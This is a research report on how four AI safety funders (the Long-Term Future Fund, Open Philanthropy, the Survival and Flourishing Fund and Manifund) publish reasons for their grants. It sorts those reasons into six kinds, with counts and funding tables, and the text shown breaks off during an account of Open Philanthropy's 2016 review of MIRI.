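# Which impact rationales AI safety funders reward: the evidence of their published grant writeups

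## The four funders and what they publish about their grants

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from causing serious harm, up to and including a global catastrophe. Some researchers try to make AI systems act as their designers intend, or to detect dangerous abilities before release. Others work on laws, standards and company practices. Much of the field works outside the AI companies, in small non-profits, in university groups or independently, and depends on philanthropic grants. Four grantmakers have published enough about such grants to study: the Long-Term Future Fund, Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Manifund. Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, and the Long-Term Future Fund announced its closure in August 2026.

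These funders cannot directly measure whether their grants reduce the risk of catastrophe, whereas a charity that distributes bed nets can count deaths from malaria. They pay to prevent an event that has not happened, often through research on systems that nobody has built yet. They can count papers and trained researchers, but they can only argue that these lower the risk. Lightcone Commons, a funding platform that opened in 2026, tells prospective donors that there are very few reliable proxies for the quality of a grant, and even fewer that are hard for applicants to game. Many funders in the field also deliberately support projects that may fail. The AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund's *Our grantmaking process* compares the fund's managers to venture capitalists, who back many start-ups in the hope that a few succeed. A failed project therefore does not prove that the grant was a mistake,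 and a funder who wants to justify a decision has to explain what it expected.

A *writeup* is an explanation of a particular grant, published by a funder or evaluator. A *rationale* is a stated reason why the grant should do good, as distinct from the activity it pays for. Suppose a fund gives a graduate student six months' salary to study how a language model stores facts. The fund might argue that the findings will themselves help make AI systems safe, which is a *direct technical rationale*. It might instead argue that the student will become a capable researcher, or that a respected publication will persuade academics or officials to pay attention to the field. Those are *indirect rationales*, because the good comes through people, reputation or policy rather than the technical results. The same project fits either kind of rationale, so a list of funded projects doesn't show which one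 persuaded the funder. How much anyone can learn about that depends on what each funder publishes beyond the list, and the four differ widely in this.

### The Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund started in 2017 as a pool of donations within EA Funds, a grantmaking programme of the Centre for Effective Altruism. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources.) A small committee of fund managers decided on grants. Most of them worked mainly in research, policy or running organisations. The fund chose such managers on the theory that people who do the work judge it better than full-time grantmakers do.

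In its first round of 2019, the committee combined independent voting with discussion aimed at consensus. The ARM Fund, whose managing director also headed the Long-Term Future Fund, has described this kind of process more fully. One manager, the principal investigator, writes an assessment of an application and scores the application from -5 to +5. Other managers may then read both and add their own scores. The grant passes if the average score exceeds a threshold, which the ARM Fund puts between 2.5 and 3. Reviewers with other expertise, chiefly in charity law, then check the grants that pass and approve almost all of them.

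Because the committee averages its members' scores, a project fails if the investigator gives it the full +5 but two colleagues give it +1 each, for a mean of about 2.3. An investigator who strongly favors a project therefore has to persuade at least some colleagues, and uses the written assessment to do so. As a result, the committee produces written reasons before it decides, whether or not outsiders ever read them.

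In 2019 the fund published its allocations with reasoning under the names of individual managers. Some of these writeups ran to many paragraphs and included the manager's doubts. As the number of grants grew, the writeups got shorter. Later reports list most grants in one line with the recipient, amount and purpose, and explain only a selection at greater length, including a $71,000 stipend for six months of advice on changes to US regulation of prediction markets. By the time of the closure, the fund had made over 820 grants worth just under $35 million, according to EA Funds. The average grant was roughly $42,000, and writing several pages for the public is a lot of work for a grant of that size.

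Caleb Parikh, who led the Long-Term Future Fund, explained why it was closing in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund at EA Funds*. Few others paid for AI safety work in 2017, but several funders now run high-volume programmes. The managers also had other projects they considered more valuable than grantmaking. And the grants that most excited Parikh often carried legal or reputational risk for the fund's host charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism: grants to individuals, to for-profit companies, or for work close to policy advocacy. Over time, Parikh began to choose what to consider based partly on what the charity could comfortably handle. The fund's record may therefore be an incomplete guide to its managers' preferences, since some projects they liked may never have reached a vote.

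The managers also declined to hand the name to a new team because they thought the track record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. About three quarters of the remaining money, some $2.8 million, was to go to existing applicants and similar projects, mainly through Lightcone Commons. The other quarter, about $0.9 million, seeded a successor at EA Funds, the Transformative AI Fund. EA Funds launched it on 11 August 2026, the date on the EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* (2026) page, and Parikh's team announced the closure the same day.

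The successor has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, and expects most of its grants to stay below $150,000. EA Funds promised to keep a public database and to issue reports, quarterly at first, that break down grants by cause area and size and include representative writeups of what the fund chose and why. This is more than the predecessor was publishing towards the end. EA Funds said the first report would come out before the end of 2026, but none had appeared by early December.

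### Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving

Open Philanthropy has been by far the largest of the four. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Oliver Habryka, who manages Lightcone Commons, wrote in its launch announcement that Open Philanthropy has facilitated over a billion dollars of Moskovitz's grants. Salaried programme officers who specialise in an area investigate candidates and recommend grants for approval. There is no public vote or score.

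In its early years, Open Philanthropy wrote about its grants at greater length than all but a few foundations. A typical page from that period starts with background on the problem and the grantee, followed by the case for the grant and a section on risks and reservations, where staff explain why the money might be wasted or do harm. Some pages end with follow-up plans and forecasts. These pages are close to ideal for studying rationales because readers can see which argument the staff treated as central and which they mentioned in passing.

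Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the organisation, said in 2016 that it had stopped writing in detail about every grant, mainly because careful public writing took a lot of staff time relative to its benefit. Later grant pages mostly consist of a sentence or two on the recipient, amount and purpose, with a note of the grant's focus area.

For nearly all grants, the only remaining source is the database. The 2025 version of Open Philanthropy's grants table gives each grant's title, organisation, focus area, amount and date. It lists $5,423,018 to the University of Oxford for an AI governance initiative, $4,132,488 to the research group Epoch AI for general support, $100,000 to the University of California, Berkeley for a bootcamp on attacking AI systems to find their flaws, and $18,548 to the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio for a dashboard of AI's biological capabilities. All four are labelled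 "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". A reader can total the grants by type of activity, but the table has no column for why each was funded, so it doesn't show whether the Berkeley bootcamp was funded for the flaws its students might find or for the careers they might go on to have.

The evidence is weighted toward Open Philanthropy's early grants. Open Philanthropy published most of its detailed reasons when the field was small and its AI grants were comparatively few, but it gave most of its AI money after it had stopped publishing such detail.

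### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund advises wealthy donors, mainly Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. For each round it recruits a new panel of evaluators, called *recommenders*, and uses software to turn their opinions into grant amounts. It calls this method the *S-process*, short for "simulation process". The fund's rounds have grown from $2.01 million at the end of 2019, the earliest total in its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, to about $34.9 million in 2025. Since 2024, an Initiative Committee has also made some grants without an application.

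The clearest inside account of the S-process is *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (Zvi, 2024), by Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who has served as a recommender four times. It describes the following steps.

1. An organisation applies, and a group of *speculation granters* reads the application. Each of them has a budget and can send money immediately.
2. Applications that attract at least $10,000 in these speculation grants enter the main round. Recommenders may pick up others, but do not have to.
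3. The recommenders read, make calls and meet three or four times for three hours. For each organisation, each recommender draws a curve: how much good the next dollar would do, given how many dollars the organisation already has.
4. Tallinn and any other donors decide how much money each recommender will direct.
5. The software goes round the table. On each turn, a recommender's next $1,000 goes to whichever organisation stands highest on that recommender's own curves at that moment, counting everything the others have already allocated. The turns continue until every budget is empty.
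6. An organisation that already holds a speculation grant receives only the amount by which the final figure exceeds it. Speculation granters whose choices the panel rated highly get their budgets refilled.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) calls the curves in the third step marginal value functions, a term from economics. They let a recommender say, for example, that "the first $100,000 is urgent and anything beyond it is worth little". Before 2024, the software accepted only the value of the first dollar, the amount at which additional money stopped having value, and a measure of how steeply the value fell in between. That made it hard to support a small grant to an organisation that had asked for a large one.

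An invented example shows how the S-process differs from a committee that averages scores. Two recommenders, Ada and Ben, direct $100,000 each, and three organisations could each use $100,000. Ada values a dollar to the first organisation at 9, to the second at 6 and to the third at 5. Ben agrees about the second and third but gives the first 0. A committee that ranked the organisations by average score would put the second first (6), then the third (5), then the first (4.5), and would fund the second and the third. Under the S-process, Ada spends every turn on the first organisation and Ben spends every turn on the second. The first therefore gets its $100,000 even though Ben thinks it worthless, and the third gets nothing even though both recommenders quite like it. Zvi concludes that, in practice, success mostly depends on finding a champion.

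The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports that the 2025 round had twelve recommenders in three tracks: six in the Main Track, three in the Freedom Track and three in the Fairness Track. The software also included a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", an artificial thirteenth participant with its own budget, whose curves were the average of the other twelve recommenders' curves. The published table divides each organisation's total among the three tracks and the Synthetic Mean Recommender.

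| Organisation | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Synthetic mean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,607,000 |
| PIBBSS (research fellowships) | $12,000 | $1,002,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,014,000 |
| SecureDNA (screening of DNA orders) | $1,423,000 | $77,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,500,000 |
| FAR AI (technical safety research) | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 | $919,000 |

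MIRI, one of the oldest organisations in the field, drew 97 per cent of its recommendation from the three people on the Freedom Track. That track's support was enough to make MIRI's total the third-largest recommended for an organisation working on AI. The Main Track recommended only $46,000, but its members included Nate Soares, MIRI's president, and Malo Bourgon, its chief executive. If they stood aside from MIRI's application, a third of the track had no say in that figure. MIRI had already received $215,000 of the total as a speculation grant, and the remaining $1,392,000 was a matching pledge, which Tallinn would pay only as other donors also gave.

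FAR AI earned its recommendation in the opposite way. No single track gave it more than $170,000, but it did well on the average of everyone's curves, and the synthetic recommender supplied nearly three quarters of its total. Broad, moderate approval can therefore still win funding, though much less money was available for it. The synthetic recommender directed $3.58 million of the $34.33 million recommended in the round, compared with $13.99 million for the Freedom Track's three members.

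All these figures show how much the panel wanted to give, but not why. Every entry in the announcement's "Purpose" column begins with "General support". For MIRI and FAR AI that is the whole entry, and for others the column adds only the name of the project or of the researcher in charge. According to a participant in the discussion under the Lightcone Commons launch post, recommenders write notes on the applications they evaluate and give applicants some feedback. The fund does not publish the notes. The public gets reasons only when a recommender chooses to write about the round independently, as Zvi has done. Zvi's companion guide to individual charities was intended to be purely positive, omitting any organisation about which Zvi had nothing helpful to say.

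Lack of time also shapes whatever reasons the panel's recommenders have for their decisions. By 2026, as Zvi reported in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), recommenders had nominally 30 hours to review over 200 applications, even after the speculation-grant filter. That comes to nine minutes per application, with no time for meetings. Zvi spent more than the allowance, sometimes several times more, and still felt short of time. An application therefore benefits from being *legible*, meaning easy for an evaluator with little time to understand and check.

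Lightcone Commons developed from this method, but it drops the speculation-grant filter and the separate tracks, and it lets evaluators ignore applications outside their expertise. The Long-Term Future Fund chose to spend most of its remaining money through it. Habryka, a manager of that fund whose organisation had helped to build the S-process software, opened Lightcone Commons to any donor giving away at least $100,000 a year. He expected the first round to distribute between $15 million and $25 million, and the tentative list of donors included Tallinn, Moskovitz and the ARM Fund.

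The platform also encourages evaluators to explain their rankings in writing, so it may well collect more reasoning about AI safety grants than any earlier process. Outsiders will be able to read very little of it. Lightcone Commons describes settings that let an evaluator keep an explanation private, share it with chosen people, or show it to the other evaluators, the funders and everyone else on the platform except the applicants. By November 2026 Lightcone Commons had decided its first grants and posted a report on the round.

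### Manifund

Manifund, a website for charitable funding, went furthest in the other direction. Its *regranting* programme gives individual experts, called *regrantors*, a budget for grants that nobody else has to approve on the merits. For 2025, it had raised $2.25 million and named ten initial regrantors with at least $100,000 each (Manifund, 2025). Most were working researchers or heads of organisations, including Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research. Money can reach the recipient within a week, and the programme encourages regrantors to make early grants of $5,000 to $50,000 to projects that larger funders have not noticed.

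Manifund's regrantors don't need a minimum average score or a panel's approval to make a grant, so the regrantor's public comment on the project's page is often the only reasoning for it. Manifund claims to provide more detail per grant than any other AI safety grantmaker. It says one benefit is that recipients can show the endorsement to later donors. It gives the example of Timaeus, a research group that probably raised more from the Survival and Flourishing Fund because two regrantors had praised it publicly.

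The claim is plausible for the years since Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund cut back, but the amount of detail varies widely. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants by 22 regrantors, totaling $5.1 million, and 146 of those belong to the cycle that began in spring 2025. They range from $50 to $200,000. For the eight largest projects of that cycle, the page also shows regrantors' comments on 19 of the 25 contributions. The other six, which came from three regrantors and ranged from $50 to $30,000, have no comment shown. Nanda's $200,000 grant to Forethought, a group that studies the transition to superintelligent AI, comes with a discussion of the group's theory of change, the steps by which its work is supposed to do good. Richard Ngo, formerly of OpenAI, gave $100,000 to Apart Research, which runs research events for newcomers, and explained the grant in one sentence.

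These comments also differ from a committee's writeup because each gives one person's view, usually in the first person. In several, the writer discloses ties to the recipient. When five regrantors backed Forethought, three left comments, and each made a separate case.

Manifund also shows proposals that did not get funded, which the other three funders almost never make public. In 2019 a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund was unwilling to publish the names of unsuccessful applicants without asking them first, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's tables list only organisations that received a recommendation. Manifund applicants post their proposals publicly at the start, and the proposals stay up whether or not anyone funds them. They have included a plan to interest Indian middle-school pupils in AI safety, a case for giving AI systems limited legal personhood, and a study of whether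 quantum randomness affects the text a language model produces. Outsiders can compare such proposals with the ones regrantors chose, but only roughly, because regrantors seldom explain why they passed over a proposal. Several experts may have rejected an unfunded proposal, or none may have opened it.

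## How reasons for grants can be sorted, and how often each kind appears

Sorting the reasons for grants into six kinds lets a reader count how often each comes up and compare writeups of very different lengths. The broader division into direct technical and indirect reasons is too coarse for a useful count.

### Six kinds of reason

A funder could have at least six kinds of reason to give a doctoral student $30,000 to build a tool that detects when a language model is lying.

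- *Direct technical*: the research itself makes AI safer. Developers could use the tool to catch a deceptive model before they release it.
- *Field-building*: the grant adds capable people, organisations or shared infrastructure to AI safety. The student learns to do safety research and stays in the field.
- *Credibility*: the grant makes AI safety, or a group within it, more respected or better connected. A paper at a leading conference might persuade other academics to take the subject seriously.
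- *Policy*: the grant informs or changes what governments or companies decide. A regulator who knows that the tool exists might require companies to use it.
- *Trust in people*: the applicant's ability, record or references justify the grant, more than the plan does. The student's last paper was excellent, and two senior researchers recommend her.
- *Funding gap*: other funders can't or won't pay. The university has no budget for the tool, and larger foundations ignore requests this small.

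If the tool never works, the direct technical reason is gone, but the field-building reason can still hold because the student may have become a better researcher. The credibility reason requires academics to be impressed, and the policy reason requires a regulator to act, neither of which is guaranteed even if the tool works perfectly.

Neither trust in the people involved nor a funding gap explains how a grant would reduce the risk from AI. An excellent track record makes any project more likely to succeed. A funding gap means that the money makes something happen that otherwise wouldn't. Funders can combine either with any other reason, and usually do. A fair count therefore needs both the number of writeups that mention each kind of reason and the number in which it is the main one.

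One real grant closely resembles the invented one. In March 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund awarded $167,480 to four researchers who wanted to detect dishonesty in AI systems. Thomas Larsen, the manager who evaluated the application, expected a modest technical benefit. He also thought that evidence of deception could help bring about a halt in AI development, cited strong references for the team, and liked the idea of new teams trying this sort of research. The writeup contains four of the six kinds of reason, more than any other text in the count below.

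A podcast in which safety researchers discuss their work and a theoretical paper that clears up a confusion both improve other researchers' understanding. This report classes the podcast as field-building because it passes on what others have found, and the paper as direct technical because it produces new understanding. Praise for somebody's past work or judgement counts as trust in people, but a bare remark that an organisation is great does not.

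A reason counts as a funding gap only if other funders cannot or will not pay for the work. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) explains a $50,000 grant to Ought, a non-profit that tried out AI safety ideas in real applications, partly as a way to make Ought less dependent on two existing donors. Those donors were still paying, so this reason is about money but doesn't count as a funding gap.

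### The activity and the reason for it

Two grants from 2019 show how far the reason for a grant can differ from the activity it pays for.

The Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) includes $10,000 for Joar Skalse, an Oxford undergraduate, to improve his machine-learning skills. The funded activity is training, but the main reason for the grant is direct technical, because Oliver Habryka, who wrote the explanation, mainly wanted more research like a paper Skalse had co-written. Habryka considered that paper one of the two most important pieces of writing on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems act as their designers intend) in the previous year.

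Four months earlier, Habryka had recommended $30,000 for Alex Turner, a doctoral student working on how to limit an AI system's side effects on its surroundings. Sorted by activity, this grant counts as technical research, but Habryka thought this line of research was very unlikely to solve the core problems and asked readers not to take the grant as an endorsement of it. His main reason for recommending it was trust in people. He admired how Turner had taught himself the subject, and researchers he trusted thought well of the results.

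Manifund's grants to AI Digest are harder to sort. AI Digest does public communication, publishing interactive explainers and demonstrations of AI for a general audience. One of these is the Agent Village, where the public can watch AI agents work on open-ended tasks. In the 2025 cycle, four Manifund regrantors gave AI Digest a total of $97,000, and all four commented. Joel Becker, who gave $72,000, was excited about testing AI systems in realistic conditions rather than on the neat tasks of ordinary benchmarks. This is a direct technical reason, because he valued the Agent Village as a way to better measure what AI systems can do. The other three mostly praised the team's past work. Austin Chen, for instance, called AI Digest's parent organisation, Sage, one of the few in the field that can produce great software.

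AI Digest therefore got about three quarters of its Manifund money for a technical reason, even though it is a communication project. In what Manifund's overview shows of the comments, no one gives the reason most outsiders would guess, that a better-informed public would make AI safer.

Inspect Evals is a shared collection of ready-made tests for AI models. The tests run on Inspect, open-source software from the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute. In October 2025, Ryan Kidd and Neel Nanda gave the project $20,000 each, and Marius Hobbhahn gave $10,000. At least three kinds of reason would fit these grants. The tests may expose dangerous behaviour (direct technical), and they save other researchers from writing their own (field-building). Better tests might also inform official decisions, since a government institute maintains the underlying software. Manifund's overview has comments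 only for the eight largest projects, and Inspect Evals ranks tenth. It can be counted as a technical tool when grants are sorted by activity, but including it in a count of reasons would require guessing.

### How the count works

The count covers 51 texts. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers wrote 32 of them: 13 in April 2019, eight in August 2019, and 11 about grants made between January 2022 and April 2023. Manifund's regrantors wrote the other 19, as comments on the eight largest projects of the 2025 cycle, which ran from spring 2025 to June 2026. The contributions that those comments accompanied totaled about $1.05 million, just over half of the cycle's money.

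The rules were as follows.

1. A text counts if the project is about AI, or if its users are mainly people who work on AI safety. This excluded 20 of the fund's 52 full explanations, on subjects such as biosecurity, forecasting and scientific publishing.
2. Only the funder's own words count. Many of the 2019 writeups quote the application at length, and applicants naturally offer every reason they can think of.
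3. A kind of reason counts once per text, and only if the writer offers it in favour of the grant.
4. Each text has at most one main reason. This is the one that the writer calls decisive, or the only one in the closing judgement. Where neither rule settles it, the first reason given counts as the main one.

One reader coded all 51 texts with no independent check, and another reader would certainly disagree about some of them. The first rule leaves out two long writeups about the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran workshops on clear thinking and had sent a number of people into AI safety. Counting CFAR as an AI safety organisation would add two cases of field-building mixed with trust.

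Each cell in the table shows how many texts mention a kind of reason, followed by how many have it as their main reason.

| Kind of reason | Long-Term Future Fund, 2019 (21 texts) | Long-Term Future Fund, 2022–23 (11 texts) | Manifund, 2025 cycle (19 texts) | All (51 texts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct technical | 8 / 7 | 5 / 3 | 2 / 2 | 15 / 12 |
| Field-building | 10 / 7 | 5 / 4 | 2 / 2 | 17 / 13 |
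| Credibility | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
| Policy | 0 / 0 | 2 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 1 |
| Trust in people | 19 / 6 | 9 / 2 | 13 / 9 | 41 / 17 |
| Funding gap | 3 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 5 / 2 | 8 / 3 |
| Main reason unclear or outside the six | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

### The Long-Term Future Fund's reasons

Direct technical value was the main reason in 10 of the Long-Term Future Fund's 32 writeups, field-building in 11 and trust in people in eight. Weighting the grants by size hardly changes these shares. The managers approved $1.98 million across the 32 grants, including about $612,000 for grants made mainly for technical value, $657,000 for those made for field-building and $568,000 for those made out of trust in people. One $316,000 grant, to a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, makes up nearly half of the field-building money.

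The managers seldom gave both technical and field-building reasons for the same grant. Thirteen writeups mention a direct technical reason and 15 mention a field-building one, but only two mention both. Those two cover the lie-detection grant and a grant to MIRI, which had its own theoretical research and had also done much to create the community around it. The managers could have defended almost any research grant to a newcomer on both grounds, but they tended to see an applicant either as someone with a promising line of research or as someone worth helping into the field.

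Trust in people appears as a reason in 28 of the 32 writeups, including 12 of the 13 that mention technical value. Three of the four writeups without it concern a workshop, a research camp and a networking event, where the people who matter most are the participants. But trust was the main reason in only eight of the 28. Direct technical value, meaning that the research itself would help, was the main reason in 10 of the 13 writeups that mention it.

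Credibility and policy are very rare reasons for grants. Credibility appears in only two of the 32 writeups, and never as the main reason. The only grant made mainly for policy reasons was $98,000 to Jeffrey Ladish in 2023, to start an organisation that would demonstrate AI risks to the public, AI companies and governments.

Six of the fund's 21 AI grants in the 2019 sample concerned AI strategy or governance, including a workshop for people interested in AI governance careers and a year's research on AI policy at Cambridge. None of the six writeups includes a claim that a government or company would decide anything differently as a result. Three rest mainly on trust, two on field-building and one on a funding gap. Habryka, who wrote up four of the six, doubted his ability to judge some of this work. In the writeup for the Cambridge researcher, he said he could not evaluate or recommend grants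 aimed at changing the public conversation about AI. The host charity's unease about policy advocacy may also have kept stronger policy cases out of the sample.

The main reason also depended heavily on who wrote the writeup. Of the 32 grants, 13 were for technical research. The main reason was direct technical value in nine of these and trust in people in the other four. Habryka wrote all four of the writeups based on trust and none of the other nine. Alex Zhu, another manager in 2019, wrote five of the nine, and said in four of those five that the applicant's research directions were promising.

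Habryka did not necessarily care less about technical value. He had strong views about which research mattered, and wrote in his account of the Skalse grant that work to clarify basic concepts was the kind he most wanted to fund. But in three of his four trust-based writeups, he either disagreed with the research direction or had not studied it closely enough to judge, so he relied on the person's record and on other researchers' opinions. Zhu mostly recommended people whose ideas he already found convincing. The same project might therefore have received a "technical" writeup from one manager and a "trust" writeup from the other.

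In 2019, the manager most excited about a grant usually wrote it up, and in later years the fund often assigned similar applications to the same person. With so few writers, the totals partly depend on which managers had time to write. In April 2019, the Long-Term Future Fund said that the length of each explanation depended on how much time its author had. The explanation for one $40,000 grant is two sentences long and covers only the use of the money, the recipient's past work and his references. A longer explanation would probably have mentioned more reasons.

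The totals are less sensitive to how the reader applied the rules. If all four of Habryka's trust-based writeups on technical research moved to the direct technical row, that row would have 14 of 32, still less than half. The MIRI writeup has the strongest case for moving, because it opens with the value of MIRI's theory and ends on the competence of its staff. A 2023 writeup about Joseph Bloom, who was studying the internal workings of a small AI system, could move the other way. It praises the research direction and the researcher about equally, and counts as technical only because the technical argument comes first.

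### The regrantors' reasons

Among the 19 comments on Manifund, trust in people was the main reason in nine, and direct technical value in two. The sample differs too much from the Long-Term Future Fund's to support the sharp contrast these counts suggest. Manifund's overview shows only two of the comments in full and the opening lines of the other 17. People often begin with praise and give their argument later, so trust is more likely to appear in the opening lines. The counts for all kinds of reasons are minimums, and one opening contains no reason.

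The projects differ as well. Of the eight largest, just one does mainly technical research, a group in Sydney called Lyptus, and only one comment is about it. The other 18 comments concern projects such as a strategy group, a blogging fellowship, the organisation behind the discussion site LessWrong, and a film, which few people would expect to be funded for a direct technical reason.

Five of the 19 comments here mention a funding gap, compared with three of 32 writeups at the Long-Term Future Fund. That fits the regrantors' brief of finding what larger funders miss. Nanda's $60,000 grant for the blogging fellowship rested mainly on the belief that the existing system had overlooked it.

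Three of the comments have a main reason that none of the six kinds covers. Nanda and Alexandra Bates gave Forethought $250,000 between them because they valued its thinking about AI strategy, or which problems matter and what to do about them. Such work may eventually change a government's decision or a researcher's choice of topic, but neither of them said which, at least in the lines shown. A looser definition of policy would cover both comments. Chen thought it good to get more people blogging about AI. At the Long-Term Future Fund, the only case outside the six kinds was a $10,840 workshop on whether AI systems could be conscious, which Parikh defended mainly out of concern for the AI systems themselves.

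### What the money paid for

The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes no reasons for its grants, so they can be counted only by activity. The table below sorts its 2025 round by each organisation's main work, and does the same for every grant in Manifund's 2025 cycle. Policy, strategy and public communication share a row because many organisations do all three. Travel to present research is counted in the same row as the research.

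| Main work | Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 round | Manifund, 2025 cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research and tools | 22 entries, $6.97 million | 55 grants, $0.61 million |
| Policy, strategy and public communication | 34 entries, $17.25 million | 40 grants, $0.82 million |
| Field-building and infrastructure | 10 entries, $3.77 million | 25 grants, $0.40 million |
| Other subjects, or unclear | 22 entries, $6.35 million | 26 grants, $0.15 million |
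| Total | 88 entries, $34.33 million | 146 grants, $1.98 million |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's three AI rows total about $28 million, and a few AI projects in the last row raise that to roughly $29 million. The rest went mainly to biosecurity, with smaller amounts for forecasting, fertility and longevity.

About 62 per cent of the $28 million went to policy, strategy and communication, 25 per cent to technical research and 13 per cent to field-building. The largest recipients in the policy row were the AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios of how AI might develop ($2.04 million), the AI Policy Institute ($1.64 million) and MIRI ($1.61 million). MIRI is in that row because it now works mainly on public communication and policy, although it became known for mathematical research. Palisade Research ($1.13 million) is in the technical row because it runs experiments on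 AI systems, though largely to show officials and the public how those systems can misbehave. Moving MIRI to the technical row would lower the policy share to 56 per cent, while moving Palisade to the policy row would raise it to 66 per cent.

Technical research received 14 per cent of the money the Main Track recommended, 21 per cent of the Freedom Track's and 27 per cent of the Fairness Track's. The Synthetic Mean Recommender gave it 40 per cent, but nearly half of that went to FAR AI. Without FAR AI, that share would be about the same as the Freedom Track's, so the figures don't show that technical work in general has broader support.

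At Manifund, technical work ranks first by number of grants, with 55 of the 120 in the three AI rows, and second by money, with a third of the dollars in those rows. Half of the technical grants were for $7,000 or less. They funded, for example, a study of how models behave when they detect that they are being tested, repairs to a widely used software library, and travel to a conference.

The eight largest projects received $1.11 million, 56 per cent of the cycle's funding. Lyptus received $150,000 of that, and most of the rest went to strategy, communication and infrastructure. Outside the top eight, slightly more than half of the money went to technical work.

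Nanda's own grants show the same pattern on a small scale. He researches the inner workings of AI models, but most of the money he gave went to non-technical work. Twelve of his 22 grants in the cycle were technical, and they came to about $109,000 of the roughly $450,000 total. His three largest commitments went to Forethought, the blogging fellowship and a project on advising philanthropists.

The split by number of grants probably differs from the split by dollars partly because some kinds of work cost more than others. A student can finish a small experiment for a few thousand dollars, while an organisation has to pay salaries. The number of grants therefore better reflects how often regrantors found a technical project they liked, while the dollar total better reflects what each kind of work costs. Neither shows an applicant's chance of success, because both leave out rejected applications.

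These activities also don't reliably show the reasons for the grants. At the Long-Term Future Fund, nine of 13 technical research grants had a mainly technical reason, and five of seven training and study grants had a mainly field-building one, but none of the six strategy and governance grants of 2019 had a policy reason. The $17.25 million in the policy row may likewise include a good deal of money that recommenders gave because they trusted a director or wanted an organisation to survive.

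### The missing row for Open Philanthropy

Neither table includes Open Philanthropy. The count of reasons omits all of its grant pages, both the detailed early ones and the short recent ones, so the results describe smaller funders and should not be generalized to the whole field.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, operates on a much larger scale than the Long-Term Future Fund. Manifund (2026) counts 189 grants worth $324.3 million from Coefficient Giving's main AI fund in 2025, and 75 worth $240.6 million in the part of 2026 that it covers. The 32 Long-Term Future Fund grants in the count of reasons came to less than one per cent of that 2025 total. Coefficient Giving's average AI grant in 2025 was about $1.7 million, and its staff usually find recipients through their own research instead of waiting for applications. The two funders' reasons could easily differ, because a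 manager with a $30,000 request from a stranger has to decide whether the stranger is any good, while a programme officer with several million dollars to place may already know the organisation well and worry more about what it would do with the money.

Even the totals are uncertain. Coefficient Giving also has a fund for global catastrophic risks, which made 43 grants worth $85.0 million in 2025. And the public database omits at least one AI grant, $160 million to an organisation called Resolution, announced in July 2026. That grant equals almost half of the AI fund's listed total for 2025, so any breakdown based on the database could be badly wrong about where the money went.

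The most promising independent source is Trace, a database that Manifund launched in 2026. It combines records from Coefficient Giving, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and many others. According to *Announcing Trace*, it covers $2.8 billion of AI safety funding in more than 4,500 grants, going back to 2003, and users can break the money down by cause area. But Manifund warns that AI assigns most of the cause-area labels and that they may be inaccurate. Where funders don't report their donations, Manifund fills in its own estimates. The labels also describe a grant's subject rather than the funder's reasons for making it, so even accurate labels would only add Coefficient Giving to the count of activities, without sorting its reasons.

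## Technical merit, trust in people and gaps left by other funders

A funder judging technical merit has to tell readers what the researchers will do, why it might work, and what result would show that it hasn't, so that others can check the judgement. For the invented doctoral student with the lie detector, a funder might write that she will record a model's internal activity while it answers truthfully and while it follows an instruction to lie. The funder could add that the recordings should differ because a model has to represent the truth in order to avoid it, and that the tool fails if it can't catch lies on new topics. Another expert could dispute any of these claims, but "Her research directions are exciting" is too vague to dispute.

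The count of reasons included any claim that the research itself would help, even one made without an argument. Of the four funders, Open Philanthropy probably tried hardest to supply such an argument, in its 2016 review of MIRI. It then gave MIRI half a million dollars despite the review's findings.

### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

At the time, MIRI worked mainly on Agent Foundations, a research programme to find the basic mathematics of reasoning machines. Much of the research was about *logical uncertainty*, or how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has no time to check, such as "the trillionth digit of pi is a 7". Few people outside MIRI felt able to judge the quality of this work.

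Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results from the previous 18 months and received five, one of them still confidential. It wanted the selection to favour work by newer staff, because a large grant would pay for new hires and it hoped to learn what they would add. Two technical advisers from a group of four (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) read each of the other four papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned outside reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda and its relevance to safety. Finally, staff and advisers met for a day to compare impressions.

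The reviewers found most of MIRI's work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with one paper as a notable exception. In Open Philanthropy's summary, the advisers judged the total output to be about what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers generally did not think solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial for safety. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning.

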